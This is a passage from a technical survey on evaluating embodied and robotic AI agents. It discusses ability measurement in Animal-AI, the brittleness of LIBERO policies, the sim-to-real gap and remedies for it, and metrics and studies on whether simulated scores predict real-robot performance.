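Here d is the distance to the food and s is higher for smaller food. The two parts are multiplied rather than added because good eyesight can't make up for an inability to move.

Suppose agent A has N = 8 and V = 4, while agent B has N = 4 and V = 8. The food is either near (d = 2) or far (d = 6), and either large (s = 2) or small (s = 6). The formula predicts these success rates:

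| Food | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near and large | 88% | 88% |
| Near and small | 12% | 78% |
| Far and large | 78% | 12% |
| Far and small | 10% | 10% |
| Average | 47% | 47% |

A and B have the same average, but the middle rows show that A has trouble seeing small food and B has trouble covering distance. A tester who used only the first and last rows would miss this difference, however many times the agents tried.

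Burden and colleagues applied the full version to 68 agents from the competition, using 69 tasks. Two agents, Redstone Blockchain AI and jinrohs, had almost the same success rates, 58% and 57%. Redstone Blockchain AI had an estimated navigation ability of 1.84 out of 5.3 and a visual ability of 1.55 out of 1.9, while jinrohs had 2.98 and 1.02. With so few tasks, the margins of error are wide enough that the difference in abilities might not be real. However, the method predicted results on tasks left out of the analysis, and for agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, its predictions were better than those based on their average success rates.

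A second experiment tested the method on object permanence, where the right answers were known. Half of the research team invented 30 artificial agents with particular strengths and weaknesses, and the other half tried to infer them from the agents' results. The second group described about 75% of the agents correctly but failed to spot the "fraudsters", which used tricks such as going to the last place the food was visible. Another agent had object permanence only in the cup task. The measurement layout had no way to represent this, so its results indicated that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms, which appeared in all the other hidden-food tasks. A measurement layout can only identify explanations that its designers thought to include.

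### Robots that learned the test

The most serious evidence against premise 4 comes from LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Researchers use it to test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many of these models succeed more than 90% of the time. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from barely visible shifts in the objects' starting positions.

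When the objects were moved further or the task was changed slightly, success often fell to zero. With objects in new positions, π0.5, the strongest policy tested, succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. A robot told to put the salad dressing in a basket picked up a can of alphabet soup that had taken the dressing's place. When the dressing was removed altogether, the robot grasped at the empty spot. It still reached for the dressing when the instruction was "xxx".

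Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten policies while changing one aspect of the scene at a time. These are the success rates, in percent, for three of them:

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.2 | 97.1 | 95.2 |
| Background | 78.5 | 92.4 | 80.0 |
| Lighting | 79.6 | 85.8 | 59.1 |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0 | 81.5 | 71.8 |
| Noise in the image | 79.4 | 76.7 | 25.3 |
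| Objects added or moved | 70.4 | 77.1 | 34.3 |
| Camera position | 15.8 | 59.7 | 4.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6 | 37.2 | 50.3 |

Three policies that look nearly equal in the first row have quite different weaknesses. Some of the changes were large, and the camera could be twice as far away or well off to one side. But π0 failed over 90% of the time when its arm started in a different pose, which shouldn't happen to a robot that understood its task.

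Rewording the instructions hurt performance less than most of the other changes did. For OpenVLA-OFT, this was largely because the policy wasn't using the words. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, it did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object.

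The policies did use their camera images rather than blindly replaying movements. With every camera blacked out, success fell almost to zero. When only the outside camera was blacked out and the one on the robot's wrist still worked, three policies succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. But the policies' use of the images depended on familiar viewpoints and positions.

Newer policies do much better on the altered scenes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a policy that succeeds 87.8% of the time on LIBERO-Plus and 98.2% on the original tasks. The policy reaches 96.2% with changed starting poses, but changed viewpoints and large rearrangements remain a problem. The paper also reports a score of 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus for π0.5, even though that policy had done badly when Zhou and colleagues moved the objects.

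Some improvement of this kind can come from training for the test, because once a list of changes is public, coping with them becomes another skill a model can be trained in. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 examples with similar changes, and its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with a new starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

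Two other papers make the comparisons more precise. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) compares each policy's results with its own score in the unaltered scenes, which separates fragility from a general lack of skill. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) ran new policies and their baselines on the same 1,506 altered tasks. When the camera was changed, one new policy solved 71 tasks that its baseline failed, while the baseline solved 9 that the new policy failed. Another new policy was almost even with its baseline on these tasks, at 31 to 28, but was clearly ahead when the robot's starting state changed.

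It took further simulated tests to show that the original LIBERO scores were bad evidence of general ability. Premise 4 is much more plausible for a set of controlled variations than for a single success rate.

### Whether animal tests work for machines

Mecattaf and colleagues argue that Animal-AI has construct validity because researchers have independently tried its experiments on people and animals. This gives it an advantage over a newly invented benchmark, but the validity may not carry over to machines. A chimpanzee that fails the cup task almost certainly knows how to reach for a cup, whereas a language model may fail because it cannot steer. Beyret and colleagues recognized this problem and provided a training arena where agents could learn the basics first.

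Practice raises a similar difficulty. Animal researchers usually want to know how an animal behaves the first time it meets a certain kind of maze, so earlier training on similar mazes would spoil the experiment. In machine learning, such training is normal. A language model's training data probably also includes descriptions of the cup task. Researchers still disagree considerably about how even animals and infants keep track of hidden objects, according to Voudouris and colleagues' 2025 paper. A machine that passes the same tests has matched their behaviour, but may have done so in a different way.

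Testers can also be unfair to machines by assuming that people would find a task easy. Voudouris and colleagues (2022) call this "anthropofabulation", the exaggeration of human abilities. For example, children don't reliably bend a wire into a hook on their own until they are 8 to 10, though the task looks simple. Testing children on the Animal-AI tasks was partly a check on this assumption, and at least six children solved each task.

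Comparisons with children can also mislead if they are reduced to a single mental age. The competition's agents were about as good as children at fetching visible food but much worse at finding hidden food, so no single age describes them.

Machines have one advantage over children and chimpanzees as experimental subjects, because researchers can reset them and train them again. If an agent seems to depend on the colour of the walls, researchers can train a fresh copy in arenas with random colours and repeat the test.

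## How simulated and physical worlds differ

Premise 5, that results in simulation hold in the physical world, can mean at least three things:

1. Training on simulated data produces systems that work on real data.
2. A policy trained in simulation works on a physical robot.
3. A score in simulation forecasts a score in the physical world.

Evaluators need simulated scores that forecast real ones. The other two claims are about training, and both could be true of a simulator whose scores are useless as forecasts. Suppose a team trains ten robot policies in a simulated kitchen, and all ten score between 85% and 90%. In a real kitchen, one of them succeeds 80% of the time and the other nine almost never do. The team has a policy that learned in simulation and works in a real kitchen, but it could not have identified that policy from the simulated scores. Conversely, a simulator could forecast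 real scores accurately and still be too slow to train a policy in.

### Brooks's objection and Etzioni's reply

*Artificial Life and Real Robots* (Brooks, 1991) gives two reasons for avoiding simulation. One is that researchers who never check their work on a physical robot may put a lot of effort into problems that don't arise in reality. For example, two simulated robots might meet at a crossing and deadlock, each waiting for the other, and a programmer might write an elaborate procedure for deciding which goes first. Physical robots would hardly ever deadlock this way, because a slightly slower motor or a little wheel slip would make one arrive a moment after the other.

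The other reason is that programs that work on simulated robots tend to fail on physical ones, because real sensors and motors behave differently. Brooks was writing about how to develop robots, but both problems also affect tests. In a simulated test, an agent can lose marks for failing at something that never happens in reality, or gain them for solving an easier version of the real task.

In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), Etzioni replied to two papers in which Brooks had argued for mobile robots as the foundation of AI research. Etzioni called robotics "neither necessary nor sufficient" for that purpose and proposed studying agents in operating systems and databases instead. Experiments with software are cheap and avoid problems, such as noisy sensors, that Etzioni considered peripheral to intelligence.

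*Building Softbots for UNIX*, by Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, describes an agent of this kind, which perceives with commands that list files and acts with commands that move or compress them. It can do real damage. Suppose a user wants to delete a file called "core-dump", and the agent's first goal is that some file should have that name. The agent could satisfy this goal by renaming the user's unfinished paper "core-dump", and its next step would then delete the paper. The team therefore added a type of goal that the agent may achieve only by finding something that already fits the description.

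Etzioni and colleagues reply that software environments are real, "in contrast to simulated physical environments". This doesn't help advocates of simulated kitchens much. A UNIX shell isn't a model of anything else, so an agent that works there is already working where people will use it. A simulated kitchen is as convenient as other software, but its results still have to carry over to actual kitchens.

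### Four parts of the reality gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap, which is a difference between two worlds, from the performance gap, which is a difference between two scores of one policy π:

G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Here J is the policy's expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. The same reality gap can produce very different performance gaps. If a simulator gets every colour wrong, a policy that steers by colour may fail on a robot, while one that uses only distances performs as well as it did in simulation.

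The most visible part of the reality gap is that simulated scenes look different from real ones. Fast simulators often model the camera as an ideal pinhole, so their images lack lens flare, colour fringes and the skewing of fast-moving objects. Simulated homes made from 3D scans have other flaws, such as furniture smeared beyond recognition.

Contact is harder to simulate than appearance in some ways, because real surfaces deform, stick and slip. To save time, physics engines usually assume rigid bodies that touch at a few points, and they check for collisions using simplified shapes. If the simplified shape for a mug is a solid block, a robot can't put a finger through the handle. Errors in the physics can also make a task easier, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in simulation just by exploiting them.

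Sensors and motors also differ. A simulator can compute the exact distance to every surface, whereas a real depth camera often returns nothing for a glass or a polished tap. Many simulators imitate sensor error by adding independent random noise to each reading, but real errors tend to occur together. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* reports that policies transferred better when the simulated errors were partly correlated. Simulated motors often deliver the commanded force immediately, while real ones respond late, have some play in their gears and weaken as the battery drains.

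The fourth difference is the range of objects and people. Simulated rooms are usually tidier than real ones and contain fewer kinds of things. Simulated people, where there are any, tend to follow preset paths and react in simple ways, so a robot might learn to rely on them to step aside.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes another mismatch: a simulator can count something as a success that would be a failure in reality, such as pushing a part to the right depth in a fixture that wouldn't hold it. A check in a kitchen task has the same fault if it can be passed by flinging a cup into the sink. This mismatch is especially relevant to testing because it can inflate scores even if the physics and graphics are perfect.

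Small differences also compound when an agent acts repeatedly. Suppose a policy makes a task-ending mistake in 1 of every 200 decisions in simulation, but in 1 of every 50 in a real home because the images look unfamiliar. On a task that takes 100 decisions, it would succeed about 61% of the time in simulation and 13% of the time in the home.

### Game images and real streets

Some of the best evidence for the first claim comes from *Grand Theft Auto V*, a game set in a large, detailed city. In *Playing for Data*, Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016) used the game to train networks for semantic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel of an image as road, car, pavement and so on. Labelling an image by hand takes an hour or more. The team couldn't see the game's code, so they recorded its instructions to the graphics card, which identify the shapes and textures that make up each part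 of a picture. Once an annotator had labelled a car's shape in one image, software could apply the label wherever that shape appeared again. They labelled 25,000 images in 49 hours, or about seven seconds each.

The team then added the game images to CamVid, a small set of real street scenes. Networks trained on the game images and a third of CamVid's training set did better on real images than networks trained on the full CamVid training set alone.

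Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2016), in *Driving in the Matrix*, trained a car detector only on images from the same game, using up to 200,000 that a program had labelled. On 7,481 real images from KITTI, the Karlsruhe driving benchmark, the detector did better than an identical one trained on Cityscapes, a set of real street scenes labelled by people.

This comparison favoured the game in some ways. Cityscapes provided only 2,975 training images, and Johnson-Roberson and colleagues concluded that a simulated image is less useful for training than a real one, because the game has less variety in light, colour and texture. The number of cars per picture was similar in the game and in KITTI, which they say may have helped. Both detectors also started from a network already trained on ImageNet's photographs, so the game-trained detector had not learned from game images alone. The result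 is still useful, since game images cost much less than labelled real ones.

Both teams tested their networks on real images, so neither result depends on the game being a fair test. To support the third claim, they would have needed to test several networks inside the game as well and compare the scores, much as the Virtual KITTI team did with its cloned videos. Still images also avoid most of the reality gap, because a car detector doesn't touch anything and its mistakes don't affect the next image.

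### Minimal simulations and domain randomization

When a policy controls a robot, it has to cope with the other parts of the gap too. One solution is to stop it from relying on anything the simulator gets wrong. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, proposed a way to do this with very crude simulations, in three steps:

1. Decide which interactions between robot and world are enough for the task, and model those.
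2. Vary everything else in the simulation so heavily from one trial to the next that no policy can succeed reliably by using it.
3. Vary the modelled interactions slightly from trial to trial as well, so that a successful policy can tolerate errors in the model.

Jakobi tried this on a robot 5.8 cm across that had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on its left or right, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulation used two straight corridors instead of a T-junction. When the robot reached the end of the first, the program turned it 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of the second. That left a solid wall behind the robot, where a real maze has an opening. The program therefore gave the sensors facing this part of the wall high values in some trials, low values in others and random values in the rest, so successful policies had to ignore them.

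An evolutionary algorithm bred small neural networks in this simulation for the equivalent of more than 17 months, which took about four hours on a workstation. Jakobi then ran one of the networks on the real robot 60 times, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. The robot turned the right way every time, even though the simulated corridors were never narrower than 13 cm.

The variation has to be between trials. In an earlier experiment, Jakobi and colleagues added the same excessive noise to every trial. The networks learned to use the noise and then failed on the real robot, which didn't have it.

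Jakobi counted a transfer as successful if the robot reliably did its task in reality. He did not compare its behaviour there with its behaviour in simulation, so the experiment supports only the second claim. The simulation would have been a poor test for policies developed elsewhere. A policy that navigated by sensing the opening behind the robot could do well in a real maze but fail in Jakobi's simulation, which he designed to make that strategy useless.

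Domain randomization applies much the same idea to modern simulators. In the case of a robot that has to pick up a cup, it works like this:

1. The designers list what they can't measure or simulate exactly, such as the cup's weight, the friction of its surface, the lighting and the delay before the motors respond.
2. They choose a range for each, for instance 150 to 600 grams for the cup.
3. At the start of every episode, the simulator draws a new value from each range.
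4. The policy trains on millions of these combinations and has to find behaviour that works across most of them.
5. The designers try the policy on the robot. If their ranges were wide enough, the real kitchen is just one more variation.

Domain randomization must vary the simulation's settings widely enough to include real-world conditions, but too much variation can make the task impossible to learn. Some versions therefore start with narrow ranges and widen them as the policy improves. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, domain randomization has produced some of the most impressive results in robotics, including robot hands that manipulate objects, four-legged robots that cross rough ground and drones that race at champion level.

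A randomized simulator can still give misleading scores. Suppose half of its cups are slippery. One policy succeeds with 90% of the dry cups and 30% of the slippery ones, while another succeeds with 60% of each. Both score 60% overall, but in a kitchen where every cup is dry, the first would succeed 90% of the time and the second 60%.

### System identification

System identification tries to make the simulator more accurate instead of making the policy more tolerant. Engineers send the physical robot a series of commands and record how it moves. They give the simulated robot the same commands from the same starting position and compare the two paths. Aljalbout and colleagues give a measure for this comparison, the replay error:

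E = (1/T) · Σ ‖s_sim − s_real‖²

Here s_sim and s_real are the states of the simulated and the physical robot at the same moment, and the sum runs over all T moments of the recording. The engineers then adjust quantities such as friction, mass and motor delay to make the error as small as they can. They may need to repeat the process, because a policy trained in the improved simulator can move the robot in ways the first recordings didn't cover.

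Adjusting a simulator's settings helps only if some combination of them makes it behave like the real world. If the simulator treats a dishcloth as a rigid sheet, changing the friction will not make it fold. Engineers can then train a network to predict and correct the simulator's remaining errors, but the network needs recordings of real dishcloths.

The replay error measures how accurately the simulator reproduces recorded movements. A new policy may push harder or approach from a different side, and the simulator could be much less accurate in those cases, so the replay error is limited evidence about scores.

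### Finding a couch in six real homes

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, tested the second claim in ordinary houses. A wheeled robot started somewhere in an unfamiliar home and had to find an object such as a couch, a toilet or a potted plant. It succeeded if it stopped within a metre of one. The team compared three kinds of system, each with 60 attempts spread over six homes:

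- The end-to-end system used one network to turn camera and depth images directly into movements.
- The modular system labelled the objects in each image, marked them on a map seen from above, and used a second network to choose where on the map to look next. An ordinary planning program worked out the route.
- The classical system used the same map but always went to the nearest unexplored area.

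The published success rates look like this:

| System | Simulation | Real homes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The three systems seem nearly equal in simulation, but in real homes the end-to-end network mostly fails. Gervet and colleagues attribute this mainly to its training on simulated images, which look different from real ones. The modular system's exploration network works from a map, where a couch is a patch of cells marked "couch" in both worlds, so the change in appearance hardly affected it. The modular system's object labeller was trained on real photographs. When the team trained a labeller on simulated images instead, its accuracy score fell from 0.45 in simulation to 0.10 in the real world.

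The fall from 77% to 23% mixes two versions of the end-to-end system. The team trained four and tried each of them ten times in one real home, to find the best one for the full experiment:

| Version | Simulation benchmark | One real home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Benchmark's camera settings, labeller trained in simulation | 77% | 0% |
| 2. Robot's own camera settings | 71% | 0% |
| 3. Labeller trained on real images as well | 61% | 10% |
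| 4. As 3, but without reinforcement learning | 48% | 30% |

The 77% belongs to version 1, which never reached its goal in the real home. Version 4 went on to the six homes and scored 23% there, compared with 48% in simulation, a smaller drop than the headline figures suggest. But the table as a whole weakens the case for simulated testing more than those figures do. Every change that lowered the simulated score either left the real score at zero or raised it, and a team that chose by simulated score would have picked a version that didn't work. With only ten attempts each, a difference between 0% and 30% could be luck, so the order of the versions is uncertain.

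The modular system's 90% success rate is good evidence for the second claim, but simulation explains only part of it. The classical system, which had no exploration network, still found the object in 48 of 60 attempts, compared with 54 for the modular one. The network trained in simulation therefore added about six successes.

Even the modular system, which scored similarly in the two worlds, failed for different reasons in each. It failed six times in real homes, and five of those failures came from depth sensor errors caused by mirrors and television screens. The simulator had perfect depth sensing, so these errors couldn't happen there. In simulation, the system failed 18.6% of the time. Over half of those failures came from mislabelled objects, which caused no failures in the real homes. Others came from passages that the scanning process had made too narrow. These are modern examples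 of the simulation-only problems that worried Brooks. A developer who relied on the simulator would have worked on the object labeller instead of the depth sensor.

### A cruder simulation that transferred better

Making simulators more realistic does not always reduce the problems these differences cause. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) found that less realistic physics gave better results in one case. Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, had to reach a given point in a cluttered office lobby without a map. Some policies trained with full physics, in which the simulator computed the forces on the legs 240 times a second. Others trained with simple motion, in which the policy chose a speed and direction and the simulator just moved the robot to where it should be a second later.

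The team ran three copies of each policy on five routes, in a scanned copy of the lobby and in the lobby itself:

| Training | Simulated lobby | Real lobby |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full physics, Habitat simulator | 60% | 40% |
| Full physics, iGibson simulator | 20% | 67% |
| Simple motion, Habitat simulator | 93% | 100% |
| Simple motion with measured motor error, Habitat simulator | 80% | 100% |

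Truong and colleagues give two explanations. Simple motion is much faster to compute, so policies trained with it got 500 million steps of practice, compared with 50 million for the full-physics policies. The full-physics policies also adapted to quirks of their simulator. For a smaller robot, a policy trained with Habitat's physics succeeded 49.8% of the time in Habitat but only 22.3% in iGibson, although both simulators use the same physics engine, Bullet. A policy that transfers this poorly between simulators with the same engine is unlikely to work well in the physical world.

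For the last row of the table, the team used a simple form of system identification. They sent Spot thousands of random speed commands in an empty room, measured the speeds it reached, and added errors of the same size to the simulation. Success in the real lobby stayed at 100%, but the robot took more direct routes.

The simplification was possible because Spot comes with its own software for moving its legs, so the policy only had to decide where to go. The manufacturer's collision avoidance also stayed on during the tests. The policies used depth images instead of colour ones, which avoids much of the problem that Gervet and colleagues found. Truong and colleagues accept that skilled handling of objects needs detailed physics. A simulator can test navigation by moving the robot in one jump, without simulating its footsteps, but moving a cup that way would leave out the grasp.

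These results support the second claim for navigation and count against the third. In the simulated lobby, the full-physics policy trained in Habitat did better than the one trained in iGibson, but it did worse in the real lobby. Adding measured motor error lowered the simulated score from 93% to 80%, while the real robot still reached its goal every time. Each percentage is based on 15 runs, so differences of one or two runs mean little, but the reversal between the two full-physics policies is larger than that.

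Since these experiments, it has become common to train robot policies on simulated and real data together. Aljalbout and colleagues report that this has helped camera-based manipulation and large general-purpose robot models. Combining the data also makes the second claim harder to test, because if a robot trained on both kinds can clear a real counter, researchers have to train another without the simulated data to find out how much the simulation contributed.

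Aljalbout and colleagues call a simulator "still problematic" for evaluation if its scores correlate poorly with real-world scores, even when policies trained in it work well on robots. If a change raises success in such a simulator from 70% to 75%, the developer still has to run physical trials to find out whether the robot has improved.

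## Whether a simulated score predicts a real one

Before relying on simulated scores, a developer has to check them against a real robot, usually by running several policies both in simulation and on the robot and comparing the scores. How closely the scores must agree depends on the decision. A developer choosing between two policies only needs the simulator to rank them correctly, but one deciding whether a robot is ready for someone's kitchen needs a success rate that is roughly right.

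### Correlation and rank violations

Recent papers mostly report two numbers. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, define both for a set of N policies, where Rᵢ is the real score of policy i and Sᵢ is its simulated score. The first is the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) ÷ √( Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² )

R̄ and S̄ are the averages of the two lists. The correlation is 1 if the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and close to 0 if they have no linear relationship. The line can have any upward slope, so a simulator that gives every policy half its real success rate still has a correlation of 1.

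The second is the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV:

MMRV = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator misorders i and j, and 0 if it doesn't )

Each policy's error is the largest difference in real performance between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it. MMRV is the average of these errors, and 0 is the best value. Swapping two policies that are almost equally good raises MMRV very little.

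Suppose a team tests four policies:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Largest misordered difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 50% | 0.20 |
| B | 60% | 55% | 0.20 |
| C | 50% | 30% | 0 |
| D | 20% | 10% | 0 |

The correlation is about 0.90 and the MMRV is 0.10. That correlation is about as high as the best recent papers report, yet the simulator ranks the wrong policy first. A team that relied on it would choose B, which fails twice as often as A on the robot. Every simulated score is also too low, by 16 points on average. Neither metric reflects this, because correlation ignores the overall level of the scores and MMRV uses the simulated scores only to rank the policies.

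### Agents that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) made an early check of this kind in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They scanned a laboratory in 3D and built a virtual copy of it in the Habitat simulator. They then tested how well nine navigation models could reach a given point in each version of the room, using a small wheeled robot called a LoCoBot in the real one. They wrote software to run the same code on the simulated and physical robots, so that any difference in results would reflect a difference between simulation and reality rather than between programs.

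Kadian and colleagues first used the settings from a public navigation challenge held in Habitat in 2019. The correlation between success in simulation and success in the real world was only 0.18, so an entrant who moved up the rankings had little reason to expect a real robot to navigate better.

The main cause was how Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along the surface, as characters do in many video games. The agents learned to use this to slip through gaps that a real robot couldn't pass, so they were rewarded in simulation for a skill that was useless in the laboratory.

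The team then tuned the simulator's settings, which included turning off the sliding, and the correlation rose to 0.844. Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on only nine models. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is −0.55 to 0.75 before tuning and 0.41 to 0.97 after. Still, the sliding is a convincing explanation for a weak correlation, and nobody would have found it from simulated scores alone.

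### SIMPLER and the robot arm

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of check to robot arms in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, which introduced a set of simulated scenes called SIMPLER. The paper started real-to-sim evaluation for manipulation, in which a policy trained on real data is tested in a simulated copy of a real scene.

Li and colleagues used system identification to make the simulated arm move like the real one. They also pasted a photograph of the real background behind the simulated arm and objects to make the scene look right. The policies they tested ranked the same in simulation as in reality. The paper also introduced MMRV.

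The green-screen method is limited because a photograph is correct from only one viewpoint. Jain and colleagues point out that most recent general-purpose policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the arm. Someone also had to build the geometry of each SIMPLER scene by hand and spend a long time adjusting its lighting and textures.

### Scenes rebuilt from video

Newer systems avoid the fixed viewpoint by using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a huge number of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs or discs. Software adjusts these until images rendered from the camera's positions match the frames of a video, and can then render the scene from other angles. The blobs supply only the scene's appearance, so the simulator also needs a mesh, a surface made of small polygons, for objects to rest on and bump into.

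In PolaRiS, a user films a scene for two to five minutes and films the robot separately. Software turns each video into splats and attaches the robot's splats to its joints so that they move with the arm. A generative model makes 3D objects from a few photographs. The user then arranges everything and writes a success check. The user's work takes less than 20 minutes, and the whole process, including computing time, usually takes less than an hour.

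Jain and colleagues tested PolaRiS on six tasks, such as putting a cup of latte on a cutting board. They used DROID, a standard robot setup built around a seven-joint Franka arm. Each policy attempted each task 20 times in the real world and 50 times in simulation, with partial credit. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 across the tasks, and the lowest was 0.81.

The team also ran the policies in LIBERO, the benchmark where scores collapsed when Zhou and colleagues changed the scenes. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although their performance on the robot ranged from poor to good. LIBERO scores therefore barely distinguish good robot policies from bad ones.

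PolaRiS reaches its high correlation only when each policy gets a little more training before the simulated test, on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data. The simulated data is about 350 demonstrations from 15 other scenes, which share no objects with the test scenes. Without this training, the correlation is too low to rank the policies.

The extra training helps because it gets a policy used to the simulator's images. In an experiment with one policy, performance didn't drop when the policy saw real camera images but the arm followed simulated motion. It fell by about 25% when the policy saw simulated images and the arm moved as a real one does, so the remaining problem was mostly visual. Too much extra training made the correlation between simulated and real scores worse again.

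PolaRiS was tested on rigid objects. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, applied a similar approach to a plush sloth and a cotton rope. They modelled each soft object as a dense network of points joined by springs, and set the springs' stiffness from a video of a person handling the object. They also corrected the colours of the phone scan to match the robot's own cameras. They trained their policies only on real data, with no extra step for the simulator. Simulated and real success rates rose and fell together. On the two tasks they also ran in Isaac Lab, a widely used simulator, the rates tracked each other more closely in their own simulator.

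Two systems automate more of the work. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single video and rebuilds each object separately, including drawers and lids that open. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 360-degree panorama of a room. Both can also generate variations on the original scene.

The table below compares these systems with three that another team tested, in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026). ("VLA" stands for vision-language-action model.)

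| Simulator | Who tested it | Policies | Tasks | Real trials | Correlation | MMRV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolaRiS | Its developers | At least 4 | 6 | At least 480 | 0.90 | – |
| PolaRiS | SimFoundry's developers | 3 to 5 per task | 7 | 725 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| SimFoundry | Its developers | 3 to 5 per task | 7 | 725 (the same ones) | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| WorldComposer | Its developers | 4 | 3 | 960 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
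| SIMPLER | *A Practical Recipe* | 5 | 7 | 1,115, shared by all three | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| VLA-Arena | *A Practical Recipe* | 5 | 9 | as above | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| REALM | *A Practical Recipe* | 5 | 9 | as above | 0.79 | 0.03 |

Some of the trial counts come from multiplying numbers in the papers' protocols. The averages in PolaRiS's second row and the MMRV for WorldComposer are calculated from published scores. The correlations aren't strictly comparable, because some are averaged over tasks, others over types of change to the scene, and WorldComposer's comes from pooling four levels of difficulty.

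WorldComposer's simulated scores seem to come from policies trained on 100 simulated demonstrations per task, and its real scores from policies trained on 50 real ones. If so, the 0.91 shows that learning methods that do well in simulation also do well in the real world. An evaluator needs to know whether a particular trained policy will get similar scores in both, and the result doesn't show that.

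The correlation that Lu and colleagues published uses each policy's average over three tasks, which also hides errors that largely offset each other. Across all policies and difficulty levels, the success rate for folding a cloth was 47% in simulation and 28% in reality, so the simulator made that task too easy. It made opening a microwave too hard, with a success rate of 59% in simulation and 71% in reality.

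### Two results for PolaRiS

PolaRiS appears twice in the table. Its developers, Jain and colleagues, measured a correlation of 0.90, while SimFoundry's developers, Ranawaka and colleagues, measured 0.31. Ranawaka and colleagues left out the extra training because they wanted to test existing policies unmodified in both simulators. That was a reasonable aim, but Jain and colleagues had already reported that PolaRiS can't rank policies without the extra training. Ranawaka and colleagues did try one policy that had received it. That policy succeeded more often in their PolaRiS scenes than the unmodified version, and they excluded it from the comparison.

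They also built the PolaRiS scenes themselves. They used object models from SimFoundry, set the camera by hand and added an invisible flat surface to stop objects rolling off an uneven table. For SimFoundry's own evaluation scenes, they had a tool for correcting object positions by hand. None of this was unfair, but a simulator's developers usually know how to get the best results from it, and another team's first attempt may not be as good.

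The scoring made the difference larger, because Jain and colleagues gave partial credit while Ranawaka and colleagues counted only complete successes. In the second group's PolaRiS scenes, many policies almost never finished the task. On a dish-stacking task, the policy π0 succeeded 100% of the time on the robot and never in PolaRiS. On a task that involved throwing away trash, all three policies scored zero in PolaRiS, so the correlation can't be calculated.

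Some of the disagreement looks more serious than low scores. At putting a cup in a bowl, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 was the worst of five policies on the real robot (68%) but the best in PolaRiS (76%). The correlation between real and simulated scores for that task was −0.40. Jain and colleagues had tested only π0, its relatives and one similar model, so their results don't show how well PolaRiS predicts the real scores of policies from other families.

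PolaRiS can rank a group of related policies after its developers have adapted them to its images, while SimFoundry could rank a more varied group without adaptation, at least on its developers' own tables. No independent team has yet compared the two systems with each used as its developers recommend.

SimFoundry's scores are also better for ranking policies than for predicting their real success rates. π0 stacked the dishes in every real trial but in only 34% of simulated ones. It put a marker in a drawer in 48% of real trials and 4% of simulated ones. Long tasks are especially prone to such gaps, because one difficult step in the simulator can ruin the steps after it. Ranawaka and colleagues therefore ran a second test that started partway through each long task, for example with the drawer already open. The average correlation between simulated and real scores on three long tasks rose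 from 0.90 to 0.95.

### Three simulators against the same robots

*A Practical Recipe* provides a more neutral comparison because it doesn't present its own simulator. The researchers matched nine tabletop tasks across SIMPLER, VLA-Arena, REALM and a physical DROID robot, though SIMPLER could run only seven. They tested three policies from the π0 family and two versions of GR00T. They varied the look of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the object to be handled, one at a time.

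REALM had the highest average correlation and the lowest MMRV, but it identified the best policy in only three of the four conditions, as did VLA-Arena. VLA-Arena's ranking matched the real one exactly when the wording changed. When the look of the scene changed, π0.5 scored highest in both simulators, although GR00T N1.7 did best on the robot. SIMPLER had the worst averages of the three simulators but correctly ranked GR00T N1.7 first in that condition. A developer interested in one kind of change can't rely on the average to choose a simulator.

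The real rankings also contain errors. Each policy had five real attempts per task in each condition, or 45 across all nine tasks. At a success rate of around 50%, that gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Two policies that are 5 points apart could easily end up in the wrong order in the real trials, and a simulator that ranked them correctly would then be counted as wrong.

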